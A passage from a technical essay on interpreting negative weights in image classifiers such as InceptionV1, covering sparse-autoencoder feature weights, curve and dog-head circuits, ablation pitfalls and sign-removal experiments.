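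Polysemantic neurons can also help exclude near misses. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) examines small networks that classify logical formulas as true or false. Some of the polysemantic hidden neurons have negative weights to the output, so their firing counts as evidence for "false". Two inputs that belong to the same clause of the formula tend to have opposite weights into such a neuron. When both inputs are on, their contributions cancel and the neuron does not fire. When only the input with the positive weight is on, the neuron can fire and subtract the excitation that the half-satisfied clause would otherwise send to the output.

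### Exclusion or cancellation

Hamblin and colleagues found a slight majority of negative weights in every ImageNet network they examined. But about half the weights would be negative if their signs were random, so the count alone doesn't show what most negative weights are for.

The case for exclusion is strongest in the early layers of InceptionV1, where the names of the neurons are most reliable. A detector could easily confuse opposing curves or neighbouring hues, and accidental overlaps between unrelated features would be unlikely to produce weights that rotate with the orientation of the curve. Cancellation becomes more plausible in the later layers, because the network mixes cars with dogs there, units like 4e:55 have several meanings, and U is low. The dog-head circuit is harder to classify. Exclusion is the natural explanation because left-facing and right-facing heads look alike,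 but the circuit's units are in layers where polysemantic neurons also occur.

This evidence doesn't justify a claim about most negative weights, because the best examples of exclusion are large weights that researchers chose for their clarity, and the best examples of cancellation come from toy models built to have too few neurons. It is reasonable to assume for now that large negative weights between well-understood early neurons exclude similar things, and that a negative weight in a late layer could be excluding something, cancelling interference, or doing neither.

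Tracing the excitation would help to separate the two cases. On images where the weight acts, a researcher can list the neurons that supply E+ and check what else activates them. If they respond to wheels wherever wheels occur, the bicycle does resemble a car. If they respond to dogs and cars that have nothing in common, as n1 does, the weight is cancelling interference. As a check, removing the weight should make the neuron start firing on bicycles in the first case and on dogs in the second. The method is weakest at judging resemblance, because a person might overlook a texture that two objects share.

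Retraining is a check that depends less on human judgement. A wider network should still need negative weights for exclusion, as the XOR network did with 12 hidden neurons, but fewer for cancellation, as in the absolute-value task. Networks of the same size trained from different random seeds should exclude the same features and differ more in which unrelated features share a neuron. Only strong agreement between them would be evidence of exclusion, though, because correlations in the data also influence which features overlap, and those correlations are the same for every network trained on ImageNet.

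A single weight can also have both functions. If n2 responded to dogs and bicycles, and n1 to dogs, cars and wheels, the weight of −1 would cancel interference on photographs of dogs and exclude a similar object on photographs of bicycles. Explaining the weight would then require separating the dog part of n2's activation from the bicycle part.

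## Recomputing the weights between sparse dictionary features

One way to separate the dog part of a neuron's activation from the bicycle part is to use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing. If so, the weights worth interpreting are those between dictionary features, which researchers can compute from the neuron weights and two dictionaries.

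### Training a dictionary on a convolutional layer

A convolutional layer outputs a vector of activations at each position in the image, with one entry per channel. The autoencoder takes one such vector, a, at a time and computes

```
f_i  = ReLU(e_i·a + c_i)               (activation of dictionary feature i)
â    = b + Σ_i f_i·d_i                 (reconstruction of a)
loss = |a − â|² + λ·Σ_i f_i·|d_i|
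```

Feature i uses the vector e_i to read from the layer and writes back along the direction d_i. The loss has one term that penalizes reconstruction errors and one that pushes most features to zero by penalizing their total activation. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The neurons n1 and n2 together represent dogs, cars and boats. A photograph of a dog gives the activations (1, 1), which the dictionary can reproduce exactly with one dog feature along (1, 1), or with a car feature along (1, 0) plus a boat feature along (0, 1). The penalty is 1.41λ for the dog feature and 2λ for the pair, so training favours the dog feature if dogs are common enough. The dictionary would then also use the dog feature for a photograph of a car beside a boat, which gives the same activations.

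Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's five earliest layers:

| Layer | Channels used | Features per channel | Dictionary size | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 | 0.0000001 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 | 0.000005 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 | 0.000005 |
| mixed3a, 3×3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 | 0.0000035 |
| mixed3b, 5×5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 | 0.0000035 |

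The dictionary sizes can be calculated by multiplying the number of features per channel, which Gorton gives, by the channel counts in Szegedy and colleagues' design. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training image. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled them in proportion to the size of their activations. Training processed five billion vectors.

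The copy of InceptionV1 matters for anyone repeating this work. The one that came with Lucent, the visualization library Gorton used, had local response normalization that differed slightly from the original. Gorton found that this changed the network's behaviour significantly, and corrected it.

### Curve features in the gaps between neurons

*Curve Detectors* described ten curve neurons in mixed3b that together span all orientations. Gorton repeated that paper's test with synthetic curves of many orientations and radii, and found several orientations to which no neuron responded. Some dictionary features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at the missing orientations. Gorton plots a subset of the new curve features and does not give a total.

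The dictionaries also split neurons that had been hard to name. Neuron 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations, and its three strongest features were one detector for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher λ. As λ rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features grew. This supports the idea that the neuron combines two curves, but it also shows that the features depend on λ, which the researcher chooses.

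Neuron 44 of conv2d1, which the Circuits researchers could not categorise, split into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex edge-like patterns. Neuron 376 of mixed3b, a boundary detector that prefers fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. Gorton offers these as examples of what seems to be a general trend, but doesn't test it systematically.

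All these results concern what the units represent. Gorton did not compute weights between layers, and so did not test the claims that early curves excite late curves of the same orientation and inhibit opposite ones, and that this pattern rotates with the curves' orientation. Gorton also did not examine the algorithm that *Curve Circuits* extracted from the weights. When Gorton writes that a boundary feature receives its largest weight from neuron 376, that weight is a component of the feature's direction within mixed3b, not a convolution weight.

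The split neurons still matter for signed weights because the two curves of neuron 359 can have weights of different signs once they are separate features.

### The weight between two features

Take one cell of a weight grid and let W hold all the neuron weights in that cell, with a row for each later neuron and a column for each earlier one. Suppose feature i in the earlier layer writes the direction d, and feature j in the later layer reads with the vector e. Each unit of activation in feature i adds d to the earlier neurons' activations, and therefore adds Wd to the later neurons' pre-activations. Feature j multiplies the later neurons' activations by the entries of e and adds them up. This gives

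```
linear weight:              eᵀ·W·d
effect on a given image:    eᵀ·G·W·d
```

G is a diagonal matrix with one entry per later neuron, which is 1 if the neuron's ReLU is open on that image and 0 if it is closed. Both expressions measure the change in feature j's pre-activation per unit of feature i. The one with G is exact as long as the change in feature i doesn't open or close any neuron's ReLU. Replacing each entry of G with the fraction of that neuron's change in pre-activation that passes through its ReLU gives the exact effect of removing feature i.

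Repeating the calculation for every cell produces a grid of feature weights like the grids of weights between neurons. Across a bottleneck, W holds the expanded weights, and the exact version of the calculation needs a second table showing which ReLUs in the middle of the bottleneck are open and which are closed.

In the dog-and-car readout, the later layer is a single car neuron with a weight of 1 from n1 and −1 from n2, so e is simply 1:

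```
dog direction  (1, 1):   1·1 − 1·1 =  0
car direction  (1, 0):   1·1 − 1·0 =  1
boat direction (0, 1):   1·0 − 1·1 = −1
```

The apparent inhibition from dogs has disappeared, and cars still excite the car neuron. The boat's −1 is an interference weight. These weights can occur throughout a dictionary because 768 directions in 96 dimensions can't all be at right angles. In their note on interference weights, Olah and colleagues call them a central issue for describing a network's circuits in general instead of on one example at a time.

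The zero for dogs is also easy to misread, because a feature's weight can be zero even when a negative neuron weight is there to exclude something. The other car detector adds a wheel neuron and subtracts a bicycle neuron. A bicycle gives the activations (1, 1) and a car gives (1, 0), as the dog and the car did, so an autoencoder trained on them can learn the same directions. It would then have one bicycle feature along (1, 1), with a weight of 0 to the car detector, even though the negative neuron weight excludes bicycles. The inhibition would remain visible only if the dictionary represented a bicycle as wheels plus something else, which has a sparsity penalty of 2λ instead of 1.41λ.

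A feature weight of zero therefore means that excitation and inhibition balance, not that inhibition is absent. Listing the positive and negative products separately, here +1 and −1, distinguishes a balance from a missing connection, but it doesn't distinguish the dog from the bicycle.

### Directions with entries of both signs

A dictionary direction can have negative entries, even though a neuron's activation is never negative. Gorton had to leave out the negative entries when measuring how much of each feature lies in the 5×5 branch. Reading vectors also need negative entries. For example, the car neuron subtracts n2.

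As a result, the sign of a neuron weight no longer determines the sign of its contribution. Suppose the weight from one neuron to another is −3, feature i has an entry of −0.5 for the earlier neuron, and feature j reads the later neuron with weight +1. The product is +1.5. Feature i excites feature j by lowering the activation of the earlier neuron, which inhibits the later one. This works only if other features or the constant b have raised the earlier neuron's activation above zero.

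With Gorton's dictionaries for mixed3a and mixed3b, each cell of a feature grid would be a sum of 128 × 96 = 12,288 such products. If the positive products add up to 5.2 and the negative ones to −5.0, the feature weight is +0.2, and a 5 per cent error in the positive sum is enough to make it negative. A researcher can trust the sign when one sum is much larger than the other, but should treat it as undecided when the difference between two large sums is small.

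The choice of reading vector can also change the weight. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) used the same vector to read and write each feature and kept only the 32 largest features at each position. Suppose the next layer copies n1 and n2 unchanged. If the car feature's reading vector can differ from its writing vector, it can be (1, −1), which gives the dog direction a weight of 0. If the car feature must use its writing vector, (1, 0), for reading too, the dog direction has a weight of 1. This kind of autoencoder then has to remove the unwanted response by dropping it from the 32, a step that the linear formula omits.

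### ReLUs and reconstruction errors

The guarantee for a stored weight between two neurons doesn't carry over to two features in adjacent layers, because feature j reads the later neurons after their ReLUs. Suppose two later neurons matter. Feature i changes their pre-activations by +3 and −2, and feature j reads them with 1 and 2. The linear weight is 3 − 4 = −1. Keep the first neuron open and vary the second neuron's pre-activation in the absence of feature i:

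| Second neuron without feature i | Contribution of first neuron | Contribution of second neuron | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| 1 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| 2 or above | +3 | −4 | −1 |

Feature i excites feature j on every image where the second neuron is nearly or completely silent, which may be most images, but a diagram would show an inhibitory weight. If the later neurons fire as rarely as curve neuron 3b:379, about nine tenths of G's diagonal entries are zero at a typical position, yet the linear formula treats all of the corresponding neurons as active.

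To see how much this matters, a researcher can compute eᵀGWd on a sample of images where feature i is active and count how often its sign agrees with that of the linear weight. Researchers who study language models can instead use a transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Weights between transcoder features skip the original neurons and their ReLUs, although whether a feature fires still depends on the input.

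The features also don't add up to the whole activation vector. If r is the reconstruction error, then a = b + Σ f_i·d_i + r, and with every ReLU open

```
input to feature j  =  eᵀW·b  +  Σ_i f_i·(eᵀW·d_i)  +  eᵀW·r
```

A diagram of feature weights shows only the middle term. Suppose that excitatory features contribute +5, inhibitory features contribute −1 and the error contributes −2. The diagram would then omit most of the inhibition. Multiplying r by the same weights gives the size of the missing contribution on each image, but doesn't identify its source.

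Part of the error is systematic. For a single feature of true size 1 along a direction of length 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder gives the feature a value of 0.9 and leaves 0.1 in r. This shrinks the contributions without changing their signs. Missing features are a more serious problem, because the dictionary may have no direction for a rare inhibitor.

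A dictionary could perform well overall and still miss an inhibitory connection entirely. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) rounded the activations of DINOv3, a recent vision model, more and more coarsely, and classification hardly suffered until a fifth of the variance was gone. A dictionary that lost a similar share could still support accurate classification.

For the classic curve circuit, a larger omission is that Gorton's mixed3a dictionary covers only half of the channels that mixed3b receives. Gorton first assumed that features would mostly stay within one branch, then trained autoencoders on whole layers and found that many features were spread over several branches. Even the mixed3b feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. Recomputing the curve diagram would therefore require dictionaries for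 whole layers, and the weights into a feature would have to combine convolutions of different sizes.

### Different dictionaries, different weights

Gorton's double-curve feature shows how the choice of λ could change a diagram. Suppose its direction is the sum of the left-curve and right-curve directions, and a later feature has a weight of +2 from the left curve and −2 from the right. The weight from the double-curve feature is then 2 − 2 = 0. For the same network, a dictionary that relies on this feature would show no connection, while a dictionary trained with a higher λ would show one excitatory and one inhibitory connection.

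Larger dictionaries can repeat a weight as well as divide it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained a dictionary of 7,680 features on all of mixed3b. A meaningful fraction of the features had directions almost parallel to another feature's. These may be duplicates. The penalty does little to discourage duplicates, because it is no higher for two copies that share an activation than for one. If an inhibitor appears as two parallel features, the diagram shows two inhibitory arrows for it, and counting arrows would exaggerate the inhibition.

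The weight between two features therefore depends on their dictionaries as well as on the network. One can check its sign by training several dictionaries with different sizes, sparsity penalties and random seeds, matching the features by what activates them, and keeping only the signs that persist. A sign that changes with the penalty λ may still describe the network correctly for each choice of dictionaries, but it can't support a claim that one particular thing inhibits another.

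### Curves as a continuous range

Orientation is continuous, so there may be no correct number of curve features. Fel and colleagues argue that the curve neurons and Gorton's curve features are fragments of one continuous structure. They replaced single directions with blocks of directions and let only a few blocks be active at once. One 16-dimensional block in InceptionV1 responded to curves of every orientation.

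As a synthetic curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split the loop into harmonics, components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn. The first three accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The second repeats every 180 degrees, which they say explains why some of the known neurons respond equally to a curve and its reverse. The concentration of variance in the first three harmonics, which they report as far from random, is more useful evidence than the presence of harmonics, because any closed loop can be written as a sum of them.

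Fel and colleagues examined activations and not weights, but the consequence for weights follows from the same formula. If a curve at orientation θ contributes m(θ) to the earlier layer, its linear weight to a later feature is

```
w(θ) = eᵀ·W·m(θ)
```

If m(θ) is a plain circle centered on zero, w(θ) must be A·cos(θ − φ), where A is the strength and φ the preferred orientation. Curves within 90 degrees of φ excite the later feature and the rest inhibit it. Any linear readout of such a circle therefore produces the classic pattern, in which similar orientations excite and opposite ones inhibit. The inhibition is real, because the opposite curve lowers the pre-activation, but the network needn't have learned it as a separate mechanism for excluding opposite curves.

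A dictionary samples this function at arbitrary points. With A = 1, four features at 90-degree intervals starting from φ have weights of 1, 0, −1 and 0. Eight features at 45-degree intervals from the same start have three positive weights, three negative weights and two zeros, so the number of inhibitors triples even though the network hasn't changed.

Harmonics change the shape of the function too. The table adds a second harmonic half as strong as the first:

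| Angle from preferred orientation | First harmonic only | With second harmonic |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 90° | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 135° | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| 180° | −1.00 | −0.50 |

Here the strongest of the five inhibitory weights comes from curves at 135 degrees rather than from the opposite orientation. A researcher with only four features, 90 degrees apart, would miss this.

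Michaud and colleagues studied how ordinary sparse autoencoders divide a circle in toy data. When every point had the same intensity, adding features kept helping, up to dozens of them, because they covered the circle in smaller arcs. When the intensity also varied, which they consider more realistic, the improvement stopped at about two features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. A feature's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs one feature for "up" and another for "down". These features point in opposite directions, so their linear weights to any later feature are w and −w. Every excitatory weight would then have an inhibitory partner only because the dictionary splits each signed quantity into two features.

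*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) places trained autoencoders between these extremes, with many partly redundant features that overlap along the range. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives a language-model example in which a feature for cold weather fires at one end of a temperature range and a feature for extreme heat fires at the other. A later unit whose response increased steadily as the temperature fell could have a positive weight from "cold" and a negative weight from "heat". A diagram of these weights would make one smooth relationship look like two opposing connections.

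Blocks avoid the arbitrary division, but their weights still don't have a simple sign. A block's coordinates can be positive or negative, and rotating its axes changes the coordinates without changing what the block represents. Reversing an axis flips the sign of its weight. Asking whether a curve block as a whole excites a later feature is therefore meaningless. However, curves at 0 degrees may excite the feature and curves at 180 degrees may inhibit it, whichever axes the researcher uses.

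The evidence for a continuous curve structure is good but not conclusive. In a synthetic test, Fel and colleagues' blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each hidden shape, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But they built the test data from sums of such shapes, which is what their method assumes. The curve result is more persuasive because the network was trained without that assumption, but it doesn't show whether later neurons use the whole loop or only parts of it.

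### Weights that remain to be recomputed

No one seems to have published the classic excitation and inhibition diagrams for curves, dog heads or cars in terms of dictionary features. The closest work is Bozoukov's, which covers mixed4a to mixed4e. It reports a circuit in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b both lead to an animal-face feature in mixed4c, and that feature leads to features for white fur and dogs' legs. This resembles the last step of the dog-head circuit, where the two directions combine.

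But Bozoukov gives no signed weights for the connections, and the circuit leaves out the mutual inhibition between the left and right pathways. The article quotes the linear formula and describes an alternative, which is to remove the activation vector most related to a feature, find the vector in the next layer that changes most, and match it to a feature by its direction. Ranking vectors by how much they change identifies an influence but doesn't show whether it is excitatory or inhibitory. Bozoukov also credits Gorton with a circuit between mixed5a and mixed5b, two late layers that the curve, dog-head and car diagrams don't cover.

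Another of Gorton's methods would make the curve diagram easier to recompute. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a dictionary on mixed3b that uses the activations for one image to predict the activations for 32 rotated and reflected versions of it. Each feature therefore has 32 directions instead of one, including one for every 22.5 degrees of rotation. The method sorted features into families much like those found by hand in the Circuits work. It also showed that a line feature matches itself after half a turn and a curve feature only after a full turn.

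Gorton didn't multiply these directions by any convolution weights. Doing so for a curve feature in mixed3a would give w(θ) at 16 orientations for each later feature. If the original interpretation holds, w(θ) should peak where the two orientations agree, fall below zero around the opposite orientation, and shift by the same angle from one later curve feature to the next.

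## Testing a reading by changing the network

Even if w(θ) did shift with orientation in this way, that would only be another pattern in the weights. Olah and colleagues propose a harder test in *Zoom In*, where the researcher must predict what editing the weights will change. They argue that this makes claims about circuits falsifiable, and that for small enough circuits the predictions become a matter of mathematics.

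Removing a single weight w changes a unit's output from ReLU(z) to ReLU(z − w·a), where z is the unit's pre-activation and a is the activation that w multiplies. Anyone who has recorded z and a can calculate the new output without editing the network. The prediction about images, however, can be wrong. If a negative weight keeps ducks from setting off a banana detector, the detector should start to fire on ducks once the weight is removed.

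The most useful result of the edit is therefore the set of images on which the neuron fires only after the edit. Hamblin and colleagues note that researchers often judge what inhibits a unit by looking at the images that most excite another unit connected to it by a large negative weight. The images on which the neuron newly fires are better evidence because they depend on both neurons. If most of them show trucks, the duck account is wrong, even if many of the images that excite the source neuron show ducks.

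### Matching the change to the claim

People make several different claims about inhibition, and each needs its own change to the network:

| Claim | Change | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The weight lowers the neuron's output on some photographs | Set the weight to zero | The output rises on those photographs |
| The weight keeps ducks from setting off the neuron | Set the weight to zero | The neuron newly fires on ducks |
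| The source suppresses the neuron, by whatever route | Set the source's activation to zero | The output rises |
| The source could silence the neuron | Force the source on while the neuron is firing | The output falls to zero |
| The proposed mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour | Rebuild the circuit with hand-set weights | The copy responds as the original does |

Zeroing a weight and silencing a source can give opposite answers. Suppose s excites p and inhibits m, and both p and m inhibit a neuron t in the layer after them:

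```
p = s
m = ReLU(5 − s)
t = ReLU(10 − 2p − 2m)
```

With s at 3, p is 3, m is 2 and t is 0. Silencing s lowers p to 0 but raises m to 5, so t stays at 0. Keeping s at 3 and setting only the weight from p to t to zero raises t to 6. A researcher who only silenced s would conclude that it doesn't matter to t, when its two routes to t actually cancel. This can happen whenever the source is more than one layer before the target.

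Forcing a source on is the natural test for an inhibitor that is seldom active while its target is firing. It shows what effect the source could have, but not how often it has that effect on real photographs. The forced activation should be a value the source reaches on photographs, because almost any negative weight will silence its target if the source's activation is high enough.

A bottleneck complicates these tests because there is no stored weight between an early and a late curve detector to set to zero. Setting the early detector's weights into the bottleneck to zero would disconnect it from all 96 neurons in the branch. To test one pair, a researcher has to rerun the branch without the early detector and pass the result only to the chosen late neuron.

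### What an average over random images hides

Researchers often report an ablation as the average change over a random sample of images. This understates inhibition, because an inhibitory weight has no effect on most of them. The weight in the earlier count acted on 700 of 10,000 images. If removing it raises the output by 2 on each of those, the average rise is only 0.14. A weight that lowers the output by 0.2 on 8,000 images averages 0.16 and would rank higher, although it never has a large effect.

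Classification accuracy hides the effect of an inhibitory weight even more, so it is better to look for that effect among the false alarms. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class. Suppose that removing the inhibition that ducks trigger makes the network classify ten photographs from one duck class as bananas, when it had classified them correctly before. Accuracy on that duck class drops by 20 percentage points, but accuracy on bananas doesn't change, and accuracy over the whole set drops by only 0.02 points.

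Inhibitors can also be redundant. If a neuron receives +5 from excitation, −4 from each of two inhibitors and −1 from its bias, its pre-activation is −4. Removing either inhibitor raises the pre-activation to 0, but the output stays at zero. Removing both raises the output to 4. An experimenter who deleted the weights one at a time would see no change in output from removing either inhibitor, and could wrongly conclude that the neuron doesn't depend on inhibition.

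### Activations the network never produces

Silencing a neuron sets its activation to zero. For a neuron that seldom fires, like 3b:379, zero is the usual value. But if an inhibitor with weight −3 has an activation near 2 on all photographs, it acts as part of the bias, and silencing it adds about 6 to the target's pre-activation on every photograph. The target may then fire on thousands of unrelated images. This apparent loss of selectivity comes mainly from lowering the target's threshold to a level the network was not trained with.

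Researchers often test a reading by replacing a source's activation with its average. This works if the activation stays near one value, such as 2. But if a source is at 0 on 80 per cent of images and at 5 on the rest, its average is 1, a value it never takes. With a weight of −3, the replacement would add an inhibition of 3 to every image that had none. It is safer to copy the source's activation from another image, ideally a similar one that lacks the feature in question.

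Silencing a polysemantic neuron can also mislead, because it can turn the representation of one feature into that of another. In the example with dogs, cars and boats, a dog sets n1 and n2 to (1, 1), and the car neuron computes ReLU(n1 − n2). Trying to remove the dog from a photograph's representation by silencing n2 leaves (1, 0), which is how the layer represents a car. The car neuron then fires, which seems to show that the dog feature inhibits it. Subtracting the whole dog direction instead leaves (0, 0), and the car neuron stays silent, which correctly shows that the dog feature has no net effect on it.

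### The hand-written curve circuit

*Curve Circuits* tests the whole account of the curve detectors. Olah built a small network from scratch using the core ideas of the algorithm that the group had found in InceptionV1's weights, and Cammarata, the paper's first author, expanded it for the article. When they showed synthetic curves to the hand-written neurons and the natural ones, the hand-written neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

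*Zoom In* had already listed the rebuild as the last of seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Most of the other six concern how the neurons respond, and could be true even if the group had misunderstood how the weights produce those responses. The rebuild tests that understanding, because the explanation had to be precise enough to set the weights of a working network. If it had left out a necessary step, the copy would have failed to respond to curves. So the test gives good evidence that the algorithm is sufficient, at least for images like the ones used in the comparison. Olah and colleagues also call the weights of the copy "understandable", which matters because training a second network on the responses of the first would also have produced a copy, but wouldn't have explained how it worked.

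The individual negative weights get much less support from it. Let s be the activation of an early detector for the preferred curve and o that of one for the opposite curve, and compare two candidates for the late neuron:

| Image | s | o | ReLU(2s − 3o − 1) | ReLU(3.2s − 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred curve | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly rotated curve | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Opposite curve | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
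| Preferred and opposite curves together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The candidate on the right has no negative weights. A larger positive weight and a more negative bias make it just as selective for orientation, and the two candidates give identical outputs on every image with a single curve. They differ only on images that contain both curves. A match on single curves is therefore better evidence for the original account's claim about positive weights than for its claim about negative weights. Comparing outputs on the maximally tense images that Hamblin and colleagues found for 3b:379 would be a much better test.

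A good fit to a real neuron's responses doesn't show that a model has all the parts it needs. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* describes a model that predicts the responses of cells in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, by combining simpler parts with positive and negative weights. Its median correlation with responses it had not been fitted to was 0.60, compared with 0.52 when it had only excitatory parts. The model without inhibition still came fairly close, so someone who saw only its result might not suspect that anything was missing.

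Predicting the effects of perturbations is a stricter test of a model than fitting recordings. Two models that match the same recordings could easily differ in the signs of their weights, and then predict different effects from switching off a neuron. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tests whether networks fitted to cortical recordings can predict what happens when experimenters use light to switch neurons on or off. During fitting, all of a model neuron's outgoing weights keep the same sign, which is determined by the neuron's type. If a step would reverse a weight's sign, the procedure sets that weight to zero.

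One can apply the same idea to the curve circuit by setting the negative weights of the hand-written network to zero, listing the images on which it goes wrong, and making the matching edit in InceptionV1. If both networks begin to fire on the same images, the negative weights probably serve the same function in both. Another option is to replace the natural neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-written ones and measure how much of the accuracy lost by removing the natural neurons is recovered. That would test whether the hand-written neurons are good enough for the later layers, on photographs as well as synthetic curves. But like other tests based on accuracy, it would be less sensitive to any single negative weight than a direct edit.

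### The dog-head edits

The article in which Olah and colleagues planned to edit the dog-head circuit's weights seems never to have appeared, and nobody seems to have published the edits elsewhere. This is a pity, because the account makes clear predictions. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. A much simplified version of the circuit is

```
left  = ReLU(l − r)
right = ReLU(r − l)
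head  = left + right
```

The edit sets the two negative weights to zero:

| Image | l | r | left | right | head | left after edit | right after edit | head after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-facing head | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Equal evidence for both | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The left-facing neuron should start to respond to right-facing heads, and its response should rise most on images with strong evidence for both directions, such as two dogs facing each other. If the neuron started to fire on cars instead, the weights would more likely serve to cancel interference.

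In the real network, the left-facing and right-facing neurons are the right place to measure this. The final detector might keep responding to heads even if the edit disrupted both pathways, because more direct routes bypass them. Inhibition between the pathways at one step could also make up for its loss at another, so finding no change after editing one step would be weak evidence against the account. The experiment should include an edit that removes all the inhibition between the pathways at once.

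### Removing every weight of one sign

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce took a broader approach to studying what signed weights represent. They removed many weights of one sign from networks trained on ImageNet and examined what was left.

They borrowed an idea from biology. Dale's law, in the form they use, requires each neuron's outputs to be either all excitatory or all inhibitory. Artificial networks don't have to obey it, but some of their neurons come close. According to a second-hand summary of Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce's paper, the Dale index of a channel is

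```
D = max(p₊, p₋)
```

where p₊ and p₋ are the proportions of its outgoing weights that are positive and negative. A channel with 700 negative and 300 positive weights has D = 0.7. The lowest possible value is 0.5, and a channel whose weights all have one sign has D = 1. In the same second-hand account, D starts near 0.5 in untrained networks and increases during training.

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce found that more accurate networks tend to have a higher Dale index in the output layer. This doesn't show that a consistent sign makes a network accurate. Because of the softmax, adding a large enough constant to all of a neuron's output-layer weights would raise its Dale index to 1 without changing any prediction.

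D might also rise with accuracy simply because better networks have more neurons that are specific to a few classes. With the usual training loss, the gradients for a neuron's weights to the classes sum to zero on every image, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of these weights where it started, normally close to zero. Suppose a late neuron responds only to dogs, with a weight of +0.9 to each of 100 dog classes and −0.1 to each of the other 900. The weights average zero and D is 0.9. By the count of signs this neuron is strongly "inhibitory", yet it mainly provides evidence for dogs.

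An older result also suggests that a consistent sign can reflect how well the units match real features. *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018) modelled the responses of many neurons, each as a weighted combination of 16 shared features. For 11 of the 16, more than 90 per cent of the non-zero weights had the same sign. The paper treats this as evidence that the features are meaningful rather than an arbitrary set of axes, because if the axes were arbitrary, a feature and its negative should be about equally useful.

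The removal experiments are more directly relevant to inhibition. According to the second-hand account, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce removed weights of one sign, starting with the largest in magnitude, until they had taken out a chosen fraction of the total magnitude. For weights of −4, −3, −2 and −1, a fraction of 0.7 removes the −4 and the −3. They then generated images that strongly activate each output unit and compared them with images generated before the removal. Removing positive inputs disrupted objects and low-frequency structure, while removing negative inputs mainly altered background textures. In intermediate layers, the channels with the most consistently positive outgoing weights responded to localized, object-like features, and those with the most consistently negative outgoing weights responded to dispersed background features.

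The method probably produces part of this asymmetry. An image generated to maximize a unit contains as much excitation and as little inhibition as the search can find. For a unit that computes ReLU(2·a1 − 3·a2 − 1), the best image has a high a1 and no a2. Removing the weight of −3 doesn't raise the unit's output on that image, because a2 is already zero. It only allows a2 to appear in the image without lowering the output, most easily around the object. This is consistent with the second-hand account, in which removing negative weights only slightly raised the highest activation the search could reach. So a generated image can show which features no longer inhibit an output unit, but it is poor evidence of how many false alarms the inhibition had prevented. Estimating that would require making the same removals and measuring errors on photographs of other classes.

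One of their findings is hard to explain as a product of the method alone. The division between objects and background disappeared in networks whose activations were not rectified, meaning that they could be negative. The second-hand account identifies the function as tanh, a smooth curve from −1 to 1. It has the property that

```
v·tanh(w·x + b) = (−v)·tanh(−w·x − b)
```

Flipping the sign of a tanh neuron's bias and of every weight into and out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The sign of any one outgoing weight is therefore arbitrary, and there is no reason for positive and negative weights to take on different functions. A ReLU neuron can't be flipped this way. This difference supports the premise of the Circuits diagrams that a weight's sign is meaningful when the activation it multiplies can't be negative.

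Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce found that the division also appears in networks trained without labels, and that it is sharper in networks trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors.

### From the network to monkeys

They also recorded from monkeys' visual areas V1, V4 and IT, which run from early to late in object processing. They generated images that each recording site preferred, then fitted linear models that predict the responses from the units feeding a network's classification layer. Removing the positive inputs to these models changed the preferred images more than removing the negative ones. Units with the most consistently positive weights had localized features, and those with the most consistently negative weights had larger, more dispersed ones.

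The signs in these models are the signs of regression coefficients, not of individual synapses, so a unit with a negative coefficient need not correspond to any inhibitory cell. According to the second-hand account, the fitting used 160 images and 4,096 network units. With so many more units than images, very different sets of weights can fit the responses equally well, and the set obtained depends on the fitting method.

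The background experiment avoids this problem because it changes the image shown to the animal. When Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce cleared the background around a neuron's preferred feature, the neuron responded more strongly. They suggest this happened because inhibitory drive fell. That is plausible, but division by the activity of neighbouring neurons would have the same effect, as it does in local response normalization, which doesn't require negative weights.

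Recordings that identify cell types would help connect the two. *Temporal and Geometric Signatures of Excitatory and Inhibitory Population Codes*, a conference abstract, used spike shape to classify 124 neurons in IT as excitatory and 37 as inhibitory. The inhibitory neurons responded earlier, a difference that a static regression on a network's activations cannot represent.

### Lesions and pruning by sign

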